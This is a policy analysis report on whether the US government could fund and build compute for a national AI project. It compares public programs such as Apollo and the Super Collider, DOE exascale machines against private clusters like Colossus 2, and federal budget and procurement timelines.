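NASA's budget began to shrink while Apollo was still succeeding. It fell from a peak of $5.9 billion in 1966 to about $4.3 billion in fiscal 1969, when the first astronauts landed on the Moon. By 1974 NASA was spending under $3.3 billion, which after inflation bought little more than a third of what the 1966 budget had. The agency cancelled three planned landings in 1970 and made its last Moon landing in December 1972. Congress paid for the goal President Kennedy had set but had little interest in paying for what came next. That is a bad sign for a project that has to keep improving its product after it first succeeds.

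In October 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, before it was finished. President Reagan had approved the project in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was about $11 billion, the Cold War was over, and Congress wanted to reduce the deficit. The government had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 22 kilometers of tunnel. Scientists in Europe later found the Higgs boson, one of the particles the collider was meant to detect.

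A change of government can have the same effect even without an overrun. In October 2023, Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an £800 million exascale computer, which can perform at least 10^18 operations a second. Labour won the July 2024 election and shelved the computer in August, along with £500 million for other AI computing, saying the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building. Labour restored the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. The delay was only about ten months, but a frontier lab can release several models in that time.

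### Public programs that kept their money

Other public programs have lasted. The Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project ran from 2016 to 2024 and received its full $1.8 billion under three presidents from both parties. It paid for the software and research that exascale machines needed, and the department bought the machines from other budgets. The first, Frontier at Oak Ridge, passed the exascale mark in 2022. The work was divided among many national laboratories, so many members of Congress had a reason to protect it, and the department needed the machines to maintain nuclear weapons.

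In June 1993, the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the space station. The next day, it voted against the Super Collider by 280 to 150. The station had contractors in many states and European, Japanese and Canadian partners, while the collider was in one state and had attracted little foreign money. Congress has funded the station ever since. A government AI project could follow the station's approach by placing data centers in many states and bringing in allies early, though scattering the computers would make them less useful for a single training run.

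These examples are all small compared with what an AI project would need. The Exascale Computing Project cost roughly $250 million a year, and an Apollo-sized AI project would cost about 500 times as much. At that size, it would compete every year with the armed services and tax cuts. The closest precedent for sustained public spending on that scale is national defense as a whole, which Congress has funded through many changes of government.

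Congress can also approve several years' money at once, as it did for the CHIPS Act, but this gives only partial protection. In 2025, the Trump administration changed the terms of $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, taking shares in the company in return for the money.

### Losing investors and losing Congress

Investors can change their minds much faster than Congress. On 4 December 2026, the day of the news about OpenAI's flat revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, although Nvidia's fall was also partly due to its chief executive's hostile Senate hearing the day before. Congress usually takes a year or more to turn against a program, which gives the program's managers time to find allies or cut costs.

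On the other hand, a private lab needs only some investors to believe in it. OpenAI turned to Gulf investors when others hesitated. If OpenAI failed, Anthropic, Google and Meta would carry on, and they could hire its researchers. A single government project would depend on Congress for all its money, and its supporters would have to persuade a majority again every year or two, including members who never liked it.

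The end of the internet boom shows how far private spending can fall. American telephone and cable companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic lines, and after 2000 they cut their capital spending by about half in three years. Global Crossing reported $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002, then sold 61.5% of itself to a Singaporean company for $250 million. Later owners used the lines cheaply, whereas the Super Collider's tunnel had no other use. AI chips are in between, since anyone can use them but they lose much of their value within a few years.

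For the next two or three years, private money looks more likely to last. Most of it comes from businesses that would survive a collapse in AI shares, and Congress has not yet approved even one year of a comparable public program. Over a decade, the answer is less clear. A defense program with broad support could outlast a financial cycle, and at least one lab, OpenAI, cannot keep losing money at its present rate for that long.

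### What if private money dries up?

The effect on a government project would depend on why investors had left. If they left in a financial panic while the technology kept improving, heavily indebted cloud companies would probably fail first. OpenAI could run on its cash reserves for a while, and the hyperscalers would cut spending to what their own businesses could pay for. Chips and data centers would become cheaper and researchers easier to hire, so a government with money to spend would be in a much better position than in 2026.

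The government might also come under pressure to rescue the companies. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal guarantee for AI financing in November 2025 and withdrew it within a day. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no bailout, because other labs would take the place of any that failed. That argument works for one lab but is weaker if they all lose funding at once. Covering OpenAI's $45 billion annual cash shortfall would take about a third of an Apollo-sized budget. Covering the four hyperscalers' shortfall, at its third-quarter rate, would take another $100 billion, though the two shortfalls overlap because OpenAI spends much of its cash on renting computers from the hyperscalers.

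Congress has acted quickly in such a crisis before. In 2008 the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system on 29 September, then passed it on 3 October. The Treasury used about $50 billion of that money to rescue General Motors, held 61% of the company for a time, and sold its last shares in 2013 at a loss of more than $10 billion. It let GM's managers run the company. A similar rescue of an AI lab would keep the lab going under private direction, so it would be soft nationalization unless Congress also demanded control.

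However, the government would find it harder to raise the money in a crash. Federal revenue fell by 12% between fiscal 2000 and 2003, partly because the stock market fell and partly because of tax cuts. A crash would widen an already large deficit. Zuckerman (2026) notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that economists on both left and right have similarly objected to an American wealth fund because a government in deficit would have to borrow the money it invested.

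If investors left because AI itself had disappointed them, Congress would probably lose interest for the same reason. Some members might still want a military project, especially if China kept spending, but they would be asking taxpayers to fund something companies had judged a bad investment. Public money would then be a poor substitute for private money, because both would depend on the same beliefs about AI.

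Even a severe crash would not automatically put the government ahead. If the four hyperscalers halved their 2026 spending, as the telephone and cable companies did after 2000, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, almost three times as much as an Apollo-sized project.

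## How much AI computing power do governments have today?

A new agency would start without computers of its own, but other parts of the government own some of the fastest in the world. In January 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a government-owned machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025, the largest known system was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 newer chips. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit at AI arithmetic.

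### The falling public share

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, traced this shift with data on about 500 AI supercomputers that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus, had chips suited to AI training and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. That threshold rose every year. They found the systems through company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models, then looked up each system's chips, owner and opening date by hand. They estimated performance by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's rated peak speed.

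Companies owned about 40% of the total performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The share owned by the public sector, meaning governments and universities, fell from about 60% to slightly under 20%. The public sector kept buying throughout, but companies bought much faster. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year, against 1.9 times for the leading public ones. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives similar rates for each sector's total capacity, 2.7 times a year for private clusters and 1.8 times for public ones. At those rates, six years of growth multiplies private capacity by nearly 390 and public capacity by 34.

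If both sectors had kept growing at those rates after March 2025, the public share would have fallen to about 11% by the end of 2026.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe it is still broadly representative, but it probably overstates the public share, because national laboratories announce their machines and enter them in rankings, while many companies disclose little about theirs. Google, for example, publishes little about where it installs its own AI chips (TPUs). Intelligence agencies are secretive too, which would make the dataset understate the public share, though a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide.

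### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI has since tried a method that doesn't depend on finding each machine. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, then uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who owns them. By this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

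That leaves about 24% for everyone else, including xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. Epoch AI doesn't give a separate figure for governments. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. However, companies appear to own most of those chips.

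So the public share of AI computing power at the end of 2025 was almost certainly well below a quarter, and the American government's part of it was very small. That part can be estimated from the government's machines.

### The Department of Energy's machines

Five computers worldwide have reached exascale speed, or one exaflop, on the standard test for scientific supercomputers, and the Department of Energy owns three of them. The power figures in the table come from Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026), a Ukrainian review of the latest rankings. The prices are the approximate values of the 2019 contracts.

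| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 29.7 MW | $600 million |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 38,400 AMD MI250X | 24.6 MW | $600 million |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 38.7 MW | $500 million |

El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons. The United States has not tested one since 1992, so it relies on simulation to judge whether its aging warheads would still work. Scientists use Frontier and Aurora for civilian research, including work on fusion, climate, new materials and drugs. They also train AI models on them, but the department designed all three supercomputers mainly for simulation and needed several years to get each one running. The three cost $1.7 billion in total, the amount the four biggest technology companies spent every 18 hours in the third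 quarter of 2026.

Lux, a newer machine at Oak Ridge, was designed for AI. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that it is the first of two computers in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, and that it uses AMD's MI355X chip. Each MI355X can do the AI work of about two and a half H100s. Lux entered the November 2026 ranking in 14th place, which suggests that it has between 2,000 and 7,000 chips, or roughly 5,000 to 17,000 H100-equivalents. That would be large for a university but small for a frontier lab.

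### What a place on the TOP500 list means

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. In the 16 November 2026 edition, China's LineShine came first, followed by El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. The top ten had not changed since June, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, by far the fewest in the list's history (TOP500, 2026).

The Top500 list's organizers explained its lack of new systems by pointing to a shift toward "AI factories", and from machines built for record speeds to ones that handle large volumes of work for many users, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, similarly links the lack of new systems to AI data centers, which are taking up the hardware. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим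 китайским сюрпризом* (2026) instead describes a market that has matured.

The AI explanation fits the growth figures better. The combined speed of all 500 systems rose by only 4.4% in the six months to November. The record for computing capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is equivalent to growth of about 80% every six months. Demand for large computers is clearly still growing, but most of the new ones never appear on the list.

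The list can also mislead people about the machines that do appear. Its benchmark measures how fast a computer solves an enormous system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Scientists need that precision because a simulation may take millions of steps, and small rounding errors can build up until the result is useless. Training an AI model needs much less precision because each adjustment to the parameters is only a rough estimate, so developers use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which carry about three digits or fewer. A chip can do far more calculations each second with these shorter numbers because they need smaller circuits and less data movement.

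Chip designers have to divide a limited area between the two kinds of arithmetic, and they now strongly favor AI. Nvidia's GB200 chip can do about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The newer GB300 can do only about 1.3 trillion, although it is at least as fast at AI work. A data center with 220,000 GB300s would equal about 550,000 H100s for AI, but it would reach less than 0.3 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, too little for the TOP500's top ten.

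Few companies submit their AI clusters to the list, since participation is voluntary and they have little commercial reason to use expensive machine time on a physics benchmark. One exception is Microsoft's Eagle system, part of the Azure cloud, which ranks seventh with 14,400 H100s. The largest private AI site, which is not on the list, has roughly 100 times that capacity.

### El Capitan against Colossus 2

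That site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX since its takeover of xAI. Comparing it with El Capitan takes a few steps. The TOP500 list gives El Capitan 11,340,000 cores, and each MI300A chip accounts for 252 of them (24 ordinary processor cores and 228 graphics units):

11,340,000 / 252 = 45,000 chips

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. AMD rates the MI300A at 1,961 trillion such operations a second, and Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion. The two chips are therefore almost equal for this purpose:

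45,000 × 1,961 / 1,979 ≈ 44,600 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would have a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The forecast fits xAI's plan for 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. It is no longer the largest by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 can supply 946 megawatts to its computers, the same as in September, while Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has reached 1,037 megawatts. At 946 megawatts, Colossus 2 has about 1.7 kilowatts for each planned chip, close to what servers of this type need, so most of the chips are probably in place.

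| | El Capitan | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 45,000 | 550,000 | 12 |
| H100-equivalents | 44,600 | 1.4 million | 31 |
| Power | 29.7 MW | 946 MW | 32 |

The chip count understates the gap because El Capitan's chips are a generation older. The power ratio is approximate, since El Capitan's figure is its measured draw during the benchmark and Colossus 2's is an estimate of what the site can supply. Even so, the power ratio is almost the same as the ratio of computing capacity, because both machines deliver about 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The government's computer is much smaller than the private one but, on paper, just as efficient.

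A training run of 10^26 FLOP shows what the gap means in practice. At 40% of peak speed, El Capitan would need

10^26 / (44,600 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 5.6 million seconds,

or about 65 days. Colossus 2 would need about two days, if a single run could use the whole site that efficiently. A researcher at Livermore who wanted to compare ten versions of such a model would wait almost two years for the results, while one at SpaceX could have them in three weeks. El Capitan is thus big enough to train a serious model, but too small for the constant experiments by which frontier labs improve their methods.

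When El Capitan first topped the TOP500 list in November 2024, it was nearly half as powerful as the largest private AI site, which had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later, it is about 3% as powerful as the largest private site. The department built El Capitan for a purpose that doesn't require computing power to double every seven months, and it has no plan to replace the machine at that pace.

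The Department of Energy paid about $13,500 per H100-equivalent for El Capitan, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the first Colossus cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. A new government project should not expect a price as low as El Capitan's, because the department signed its contract before the AI boom raised prices, and a chipmaker may accept less from a prestigious customer. But even at $35,000 each, the 1.4 million H100-equivalents needed to match Colossus 2 would cost $49 billion, a little over a third of one year's budget for an Apollo-sized project. The government could afford that, but it would also have to get the chips, the site and the electricity.

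### Adding the other public machines

Frontier and Aurora don't change the overall conclusion much. Frontier's MI250X chips are from 2021 and do only about a fifth as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the whole machine comes to about 7,400 H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit arithmetic, which suits these older chips better, would double that. Intel's rated speeds would put Aurora at about 54,000 H100-equivalents, ahead of El Capitan, but this is probably too high, since Aurora reached 11.6 exaflops and El Capitan 16.7 on a separate benchmark that mostly uses low-precision arithmetic.

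Taken at face value, the three machines add up to about 106,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of Colossus 2's total. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's AI compute, the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and the department's three machines made up roughly 0.5% of it. Lux and older machines such as Perlmutter in California would raise the share only slightly. This estimate excludes any computers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies own, but they would need several million H100-equivalents to bring the federal share close to the 20% that Pilz and colleagues found for the public sector worldwide.

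Europe's best public machine, JUPITER at the Jülich research center in Germany, reached exactly one exaflop with about 23,500 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip includes a graphics processor similar to an H100, so JUPITER's AI capacity is a little over half of El Capitan's. China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads the TOP500 list with 2.198 exaflops, but it has no AI accelerators. It runs on about 45,000 ordinary processors of Chinese design, called LX2. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, gives the LX2's 64-bit speed as 60.3 trillion operations a second, about 45 times that of a GB300. This is excellent for simulation but of limited help with AI. On the low-precision benchmark, LineShine reached only 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's result (TOP500, 2026). LineShine's rank is a poor guide to China's position in AI, because the country's large AI clusters are elsewhere, and companies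 own some of the biggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than twice El Capitan's capacity.

### How much of this could a project use?

The American machines are also busy. Scientists from three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, share El Capitan, which runs on a classified network, so most AI researchers would need a security clearance to use it. Dozens of research teams win up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora in a yearly competition called INCITE. Most of the rest goes to the Energy Department's own research priorities and to projects chosen by the laboratories that host the two machines. A team given a twentieth of El Capitan would need about three and a half years for the 10^26 FLOP run.

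The government owns the machines, so a president who considered AI urgent enough could in principle order the laboratories to clear their schedules of other users. On Frontier and Aurora, this would interrupt the work of hundreds of scientists for a fairly small gain in AI. On El Capitan, it would delay work that supports the nuclear arsenal, and the military would probably object.

Even if the three machines had no other work, they would not be equivalent to one large machine. They are in California, Tennessee and Illinois, and they use two generations of AMD chips and one of Intel's. Software that runs well on one needs substantial work to run well on another, and most frontier labs have written their software for chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Engineers can spread a training run over several distant sites, but the slowest machines and the connections between sites would limit its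 speed. A project would do better to use El Capitan alone for training and the others for smaller experiments or for running finished models.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, so a government project would need much less than the hyperscalers' 71% share to match one lab. It would still need many times what the Department of Energy has. Argonne's planned center with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than twice as much as the three existing machines combined, but less than a fifth of what Colossus 2 has now.

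## How long does a government take to fund and build a large AI machine?

The Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 AI chips for Argonne in October 2025. In July 2026, Argonne was still asking companies how to finance and build such a machine. A frontier lab can start building as soon as its managers and investors agree. A federal agency first needs Congress to pass an appropriation, a law that lets it spend a given sum for a given purpose, and then has to choose suppliers under public rules. Each step can take more than a year, although some of the slowest federal machines were late for other reasons.

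### From a plan to an appropriation

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, and agencies begin planning for it about 18 months earlier. For fiscal 2028, the official calendar looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Agencies start to plan their requests |
| September 2026 | Agencies send their requests to the White House budget office |
| Late November 2026 | The budget office sends back its decisions, which agencies can appeal |
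| February 2027 | The president sends a budget to Congress |
| February to September 2027 | Committees hold hearings and write 12 spending bills |
| 1 October 2027 | The fiscal year begins |

A president who decided on an AI project in December 2026 could still add it to the February budget request, but only by overruling plans agencies had made months earlier. If Congress then kept to its calendar, the project would get its first money ten months after the decision.

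Congress almost never passes all its regular spending bills on time. It has done so in only four years since the current calendar took effect with fiscal 1977, most recently for fiscal 1997. It finished the bills for fiscal 2024 in March 2024, almost six months late. For fiscal 2025 it never passed them and extended stopgap funding for the whole year. The Department of Energy got its full budget for fiscal 2026 in late January 2026, almost four months late.

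Agencies also need time to spend money after Congress approves it. The tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 included $150 million for AI models trained on the Department of Energy's scientific data. The department took its first public step toward outside partners 19 weeks later, on 13 November, when it published its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). A government shutdown took up six of those weeks. Agencies use such requests to survey the market, without committing anyone to buy or sell. Replies were due in January 2026. The consortium was at work by July, when the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page described what Argonne's staff were doing for it.

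An agency in a hurry can move money from its existing programs, within limits that Congress sets, but those who lose money will object. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that in November 2026 Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Even the Office of Science's whole budget would be far too small for a frontier project.

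Congress can act much faster by passing a supplemental appropriation, which it can do at any time of year. In March 2020, President Trump signed a bill providing $8.3 billion for the response to Covid 11 days after the White House asked for money. An AI project could get its first year's budget this way if Congress saw AI as an emergency. Later budgets would probably have to go through the ordinary calendar.

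### Stopgaps and shutdowns

When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at their earlier levels. These laws usually bar new programs because Congress is supposed to decide first whether it wants them. An existing laboratory can therefore keep paying its staff and suppliers, but a new AI project would have to wait. Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs it considers urgent.

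If Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, agencies without funding have to shut down. Federal law forbids them to spend money or sign contracts without funding from Congress, except for work that protects life and property. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, the longest in American history at the time. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency sent home about 1,400 employees on 20 October. Contractors at the national laboratories mostly kept working because they still had money from earlier years. A new AI project would have much less protection, since it would have no money left over from earlier years.

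Fiscal 2027 has started similarly. The House passed a stopgap on 1 September 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*), and it runs out on 11 December. On 30 November, Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that both chambers still had work to do on the 12 regular bills and that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Without one, agencies would face their third funding lapse of 2026. Congress is divided over defense spending and money for war (Griffiths, 2026, *Will There Be a Government Shutdown in December 2026?*).

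Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's spending committee, expects the next stopgap to last until February or March. The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March, which would leave agencies without new budgets for half the fiscal year. It has also asked for exceptions, including one for Golden Dome, the president's planned missile defense system. A president who cared as much about an AI project could ask for an exception for it too, but Congress would still have to agree.

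### How the Department of Energy buys a supercomputer

After the department agrees that a laboratory needs a new machine, the laboratory asks chipmakers in confidence what they expect to be selling in several years. It then publishes a request for proposals, with a set of scientific programs that the machine must run well. Companies bid with designs based on chips they have yet to make. Reviewers score the bids, the laboratory negotiates a price, and the department approves the contract.

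While the winning company develops the chips, the laboratory prepares the building, usually by adding a new electricity supply and cooling system. Installation takes several months. The laboratory then runs acceptance tests to check that the machine works, reaches the promised speed and stays stable for weeks under a normal load. A few research teams get early access, and the rest get it when the machine is reliable.

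The department followed roughly this process for all three of its exascale machines.

| Step | Aurora | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | January 2014 | April 2018 | April 2018 |
| Contract announced | April 2015, new terms in March 2019 | May 2019 | August 2019 |
| Delivery first promised for | 2018, later 2021 | 2021 | late 2022 |
| Hardware installed | June 2023 | October 2021 | from July 2023 into 2024 |
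| One exaflop on the TOP500 list | May 2024 | May 2022 | November 2024 |
| Open to its regular users | January 2025 | April 2023 | 2025 |
| Total time | 11 years | 5 years | about 7 years |

These laboratories have experience buying supercomputers, so five years looks like a good result for this method. Oak Ridge, for example, has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and each of the last four was the fastest in the world when it opened, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2025).

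### Procurement rules and unfinished chips

Frontier's five years divide into four periods. Choosing a supplier and agreeing the contract took 13 months. Another 29 months passed before the last cabinet arrived, mainly because AMD had to design and manufacture a new chip, which it launched in November 2021. Engineers needed seven months to get the machine to one exaflop and 11 more to make it dependable enough for all its users. In the autumn of 2022, Frontier's director said a machine of its size would run for only hours between failures.

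Only the first 13 months went mainly to rules and procedure, and some of that time was spent comparing designs, which a company would also have to do. The other 47 months went into building something new. A frontier AI project could avoid much of that work by buying chips already on sale, in the same racks that cloud companies use. It would still have to find faults in a very large machine, but its suppliers would have seen most of them before.

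The Aurora supercomputer was late almost entirely because of engineering problems. Intel won the original order with a chip it cancelled in 2017. The Energy Department then asked for a much faster machine by 2021, and Intel had trouble manufacturing the replacement chip. Congress kept funding Aurora throughout, so a faster budget process would have saved very little time.

The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract shows how long the law alone can delay a purchase. The Pentagon asked for bids in July 2018 for up to $10 billion of computing services, most of which cloud companies already sold to other customers. It chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump had interfered because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and split a new one among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and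 Oracle in December 2022, almost four and a half years after it first asked for bids.

JEDI was an extreme case, and the Pentagon made lawsuits more likely by insisting on a single winner. But a government AI project would have the same problem, because it might place orders worth tens of billions of dollars with one chipmaker or cloud company, and the losing bidders would have every reason to sue.

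### Lux and the 2025 partnerships

In October 2025, during the shutdown, the department announced several machines under a different arrangement. Chipmakers and cloud companies would put up part of the money and build quickly with existing chips, in return for some of the computing power. *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025), a supercomputing specialist's account of the field's main annual conference, describes the year's big new systems as designed for AI first. Laboratories had to choose between AI and traditional simulation, and were beginning to choose AI.

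Oak Ridge announced two AMD machines, Discovery and Lux, on 27 October. MeriTalk reported that the laboratory would buy Discovery through a traditional purchase, for delivery in 2028, and get Lux through a partnership in early 2026. Oak Ridge asked for bids on Discovery in the summer of 2024, so the traditional purchase will take about four years if it stays on schedule. For Lux, the laboratory supplies the site and runs the facility, and its corporate partners design, build and help pay for the machine, according to Jon Peddie Research.

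Oak Ridge National Laboratory had promised to deploy Lux in early 2026, but in July StorageReview described it as still under construction, with the first funded projects due to start in October. Lux entered the TOP500 list on 16 November, and four days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. It was about half a year late, but it went from announcement to operation in a little under 13 months, much faster than Frontier, which took four years from its contract. However, Lux was also much easier to build, because it uses a few thousand chips that AMD was already selling when the partners made their deal.

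Argonne's partnership with Nvidia and Oracle was much more ambitious. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the laboratory would get two machines, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Construction of Equinox would begin immediately. The department promised it for 2026, and NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of that year. Solstice had no date, and Lockwood noted that it was unclear who was paying for it or where it would be located.

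Neither machine seems to have progressed far by the summer of 2026. In June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* page described both as "in the planning stages", so Equinox was still unbuilt near the end of the first half of the year. In July, the laboratory's computing facility still described both as being in early development.

On 21 July, Argonne published a request for information about a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation". The center would have the computing power of 100,000 graphics chips, with Nvidia as the main supplier, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). This is probably Solstice in a new form, since the laboratory, the number of chips and the chipmaker are the same. Argonne was looking for one or more private partners to build or integrate the center. In October, Oracle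 had seemed likely to fill that role.

In the request, Argonne also answered part of Lockwood's question about money. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reported that Argonne wanted to avoid using taxpayers' money for most of the center and estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment in its first 18 months. Argonne invited companies and other organizations to share the cost, sponsor the center or reserve time on it. Nine months after announcing the machine, the government had returned to a step that normally comes before it asks for bids.

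Who would use the center was also undecided. On 20 August, the day before replies were due, CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organizations, asked Argonne to keep affordable access for students and for researchers at smaller universities, and to let groups of small institutions reserve time together. These are reasonable requests for a national science facility, but each adds people whom Argonne has to consult. A project built only to train frontier models could skip most of this consultation, but it would lose support from universities and their members of Congress.

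If Argonne chose its partners in early 2027 and the first phase then took 18 months, the center would open in mid-2028, more than two and a half years after the Solstice announcement. Private investors would first have to believe they could earn back $6 billion from a machine meant for science. They may reasonably prefer to put the same chips in a commercial data center, where customers are already waiting.

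Other federal machines are on similar schedules. Los Alamos expects to fully deploy its next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028, according to the department's nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is at the same early stage as Argonne. It has asked industry how to build an AI data center, FedScoop reported.

### How quickly companies build

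xAI built the first part of Colossus in Memphis, with 100,000 chips, in just over four months in 2024. Berg and Ho note that 16 months for a similar project would normally count as very impressive. The company saved time by moving into an empty factory, and it ran gas turbines on the site before it had an air permit for them. It argued that temporary turbines didn't need one, which local residents and environmental lawyers disputed. A federal agency could also look for an empty factory, but it would find it much harder to start first and settle the permits later.

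The campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, is a better guide to how long a large new site takes to build. The developer, Crusoe, broke ground in June 2024, and the first two buildings were running by September 2025, 15 months later. Each has room for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips. Crusoe planned to finish all eight buildings, with 1.2 gigawatts of power, by mid-2026, about two years after it started.

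Company timelines look shorter partly because they leave out work done before construction. Crusoe had already found the land and arranged much of the power and finance before it broke ground at Abilene. The fairest comparisons for the 15 months that Abilene's first buildings took are Frontier's 47 months from contract to regular use and Lux's 13 months from announcement to operation. Lux was quicker, but it needed only a small fraction of the chips and went into an existing laboratory. The government is at a disadvantage mainly in the months before construction, and some of its machines, such as Solstice, are still at that stage.

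### Shortcuts and their limits

An other transaction agreement is a government contract exempt from most procurement rules. Congress gave NASA the power to use these agreements in 1958 and later extended it to the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and several other agencies. Officials can negotiate the terms almost as a company would, and the supplier doesn't have to adopt the government's special accounting system. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, uses these agreements and aims to award them within 60 to 90 days. If the Pentagon held a competition for a prototype and the prototype works, it can order full production from the same company without another competition.

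In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon used such agreements to hire OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for up to $200 million each. An Apollo-sized AI project would spend as much every year as 660 agreements of that size. Agencies can sign much larger agreements, but these have generally needed senior officials' approval, and Congress expects advance notice. For prototypes, the Pentagon also normally has to involve a company that does little ordinary defense work or make the supplier pay at least a third of the cost. Most AI labs would easily meet the first condition.

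These agreements shorten only the contracting stage. They would have saved Frontier a few months and Aurora almost no time. An agency still needs an appropriation before it can sign one. Because ordinary rules don't apply, officials may also have less information about a supplier's costs and fewer ways to check whether they are overpaying, which matters more for a $50 billion purchase than for a $200 million one.

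The government can also let companies build on its land. In April 2025, the Department of Energy asked for advice on building private AI data centers at 16 of its sites, including Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. It chose four sites in July and hoped to have data centers running by the end of 2027. Many of these sites have spare land, guards and strong power connections. But a federal lease usually requires an environmental review, which a company building on private land can often avoid. President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to shorten these reviews for data centers.

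When a company builds a private data center on federal land, it owns the chips and can rent them to whomever it likes, unless the lease gives the government a share. The department describes even the newer partnerships as "shared computing power between government and industry". Sharing is a sensible way to get a science machine without waiting for Congress. But a government-run AI project would need control of the whole machine, and investors who had paid for it would want something in return.

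Renting chips is faster still. As part of the Argonne deal, Oracle promised the department immediate access to Nvidia chips in Oracle's data centers. A government could begin small experiments this way within weeks, while it waited for its own site. A frontier training run would need tens of thousands of chips in one place, and the companies that own them have usually promised them to customers years in advance.

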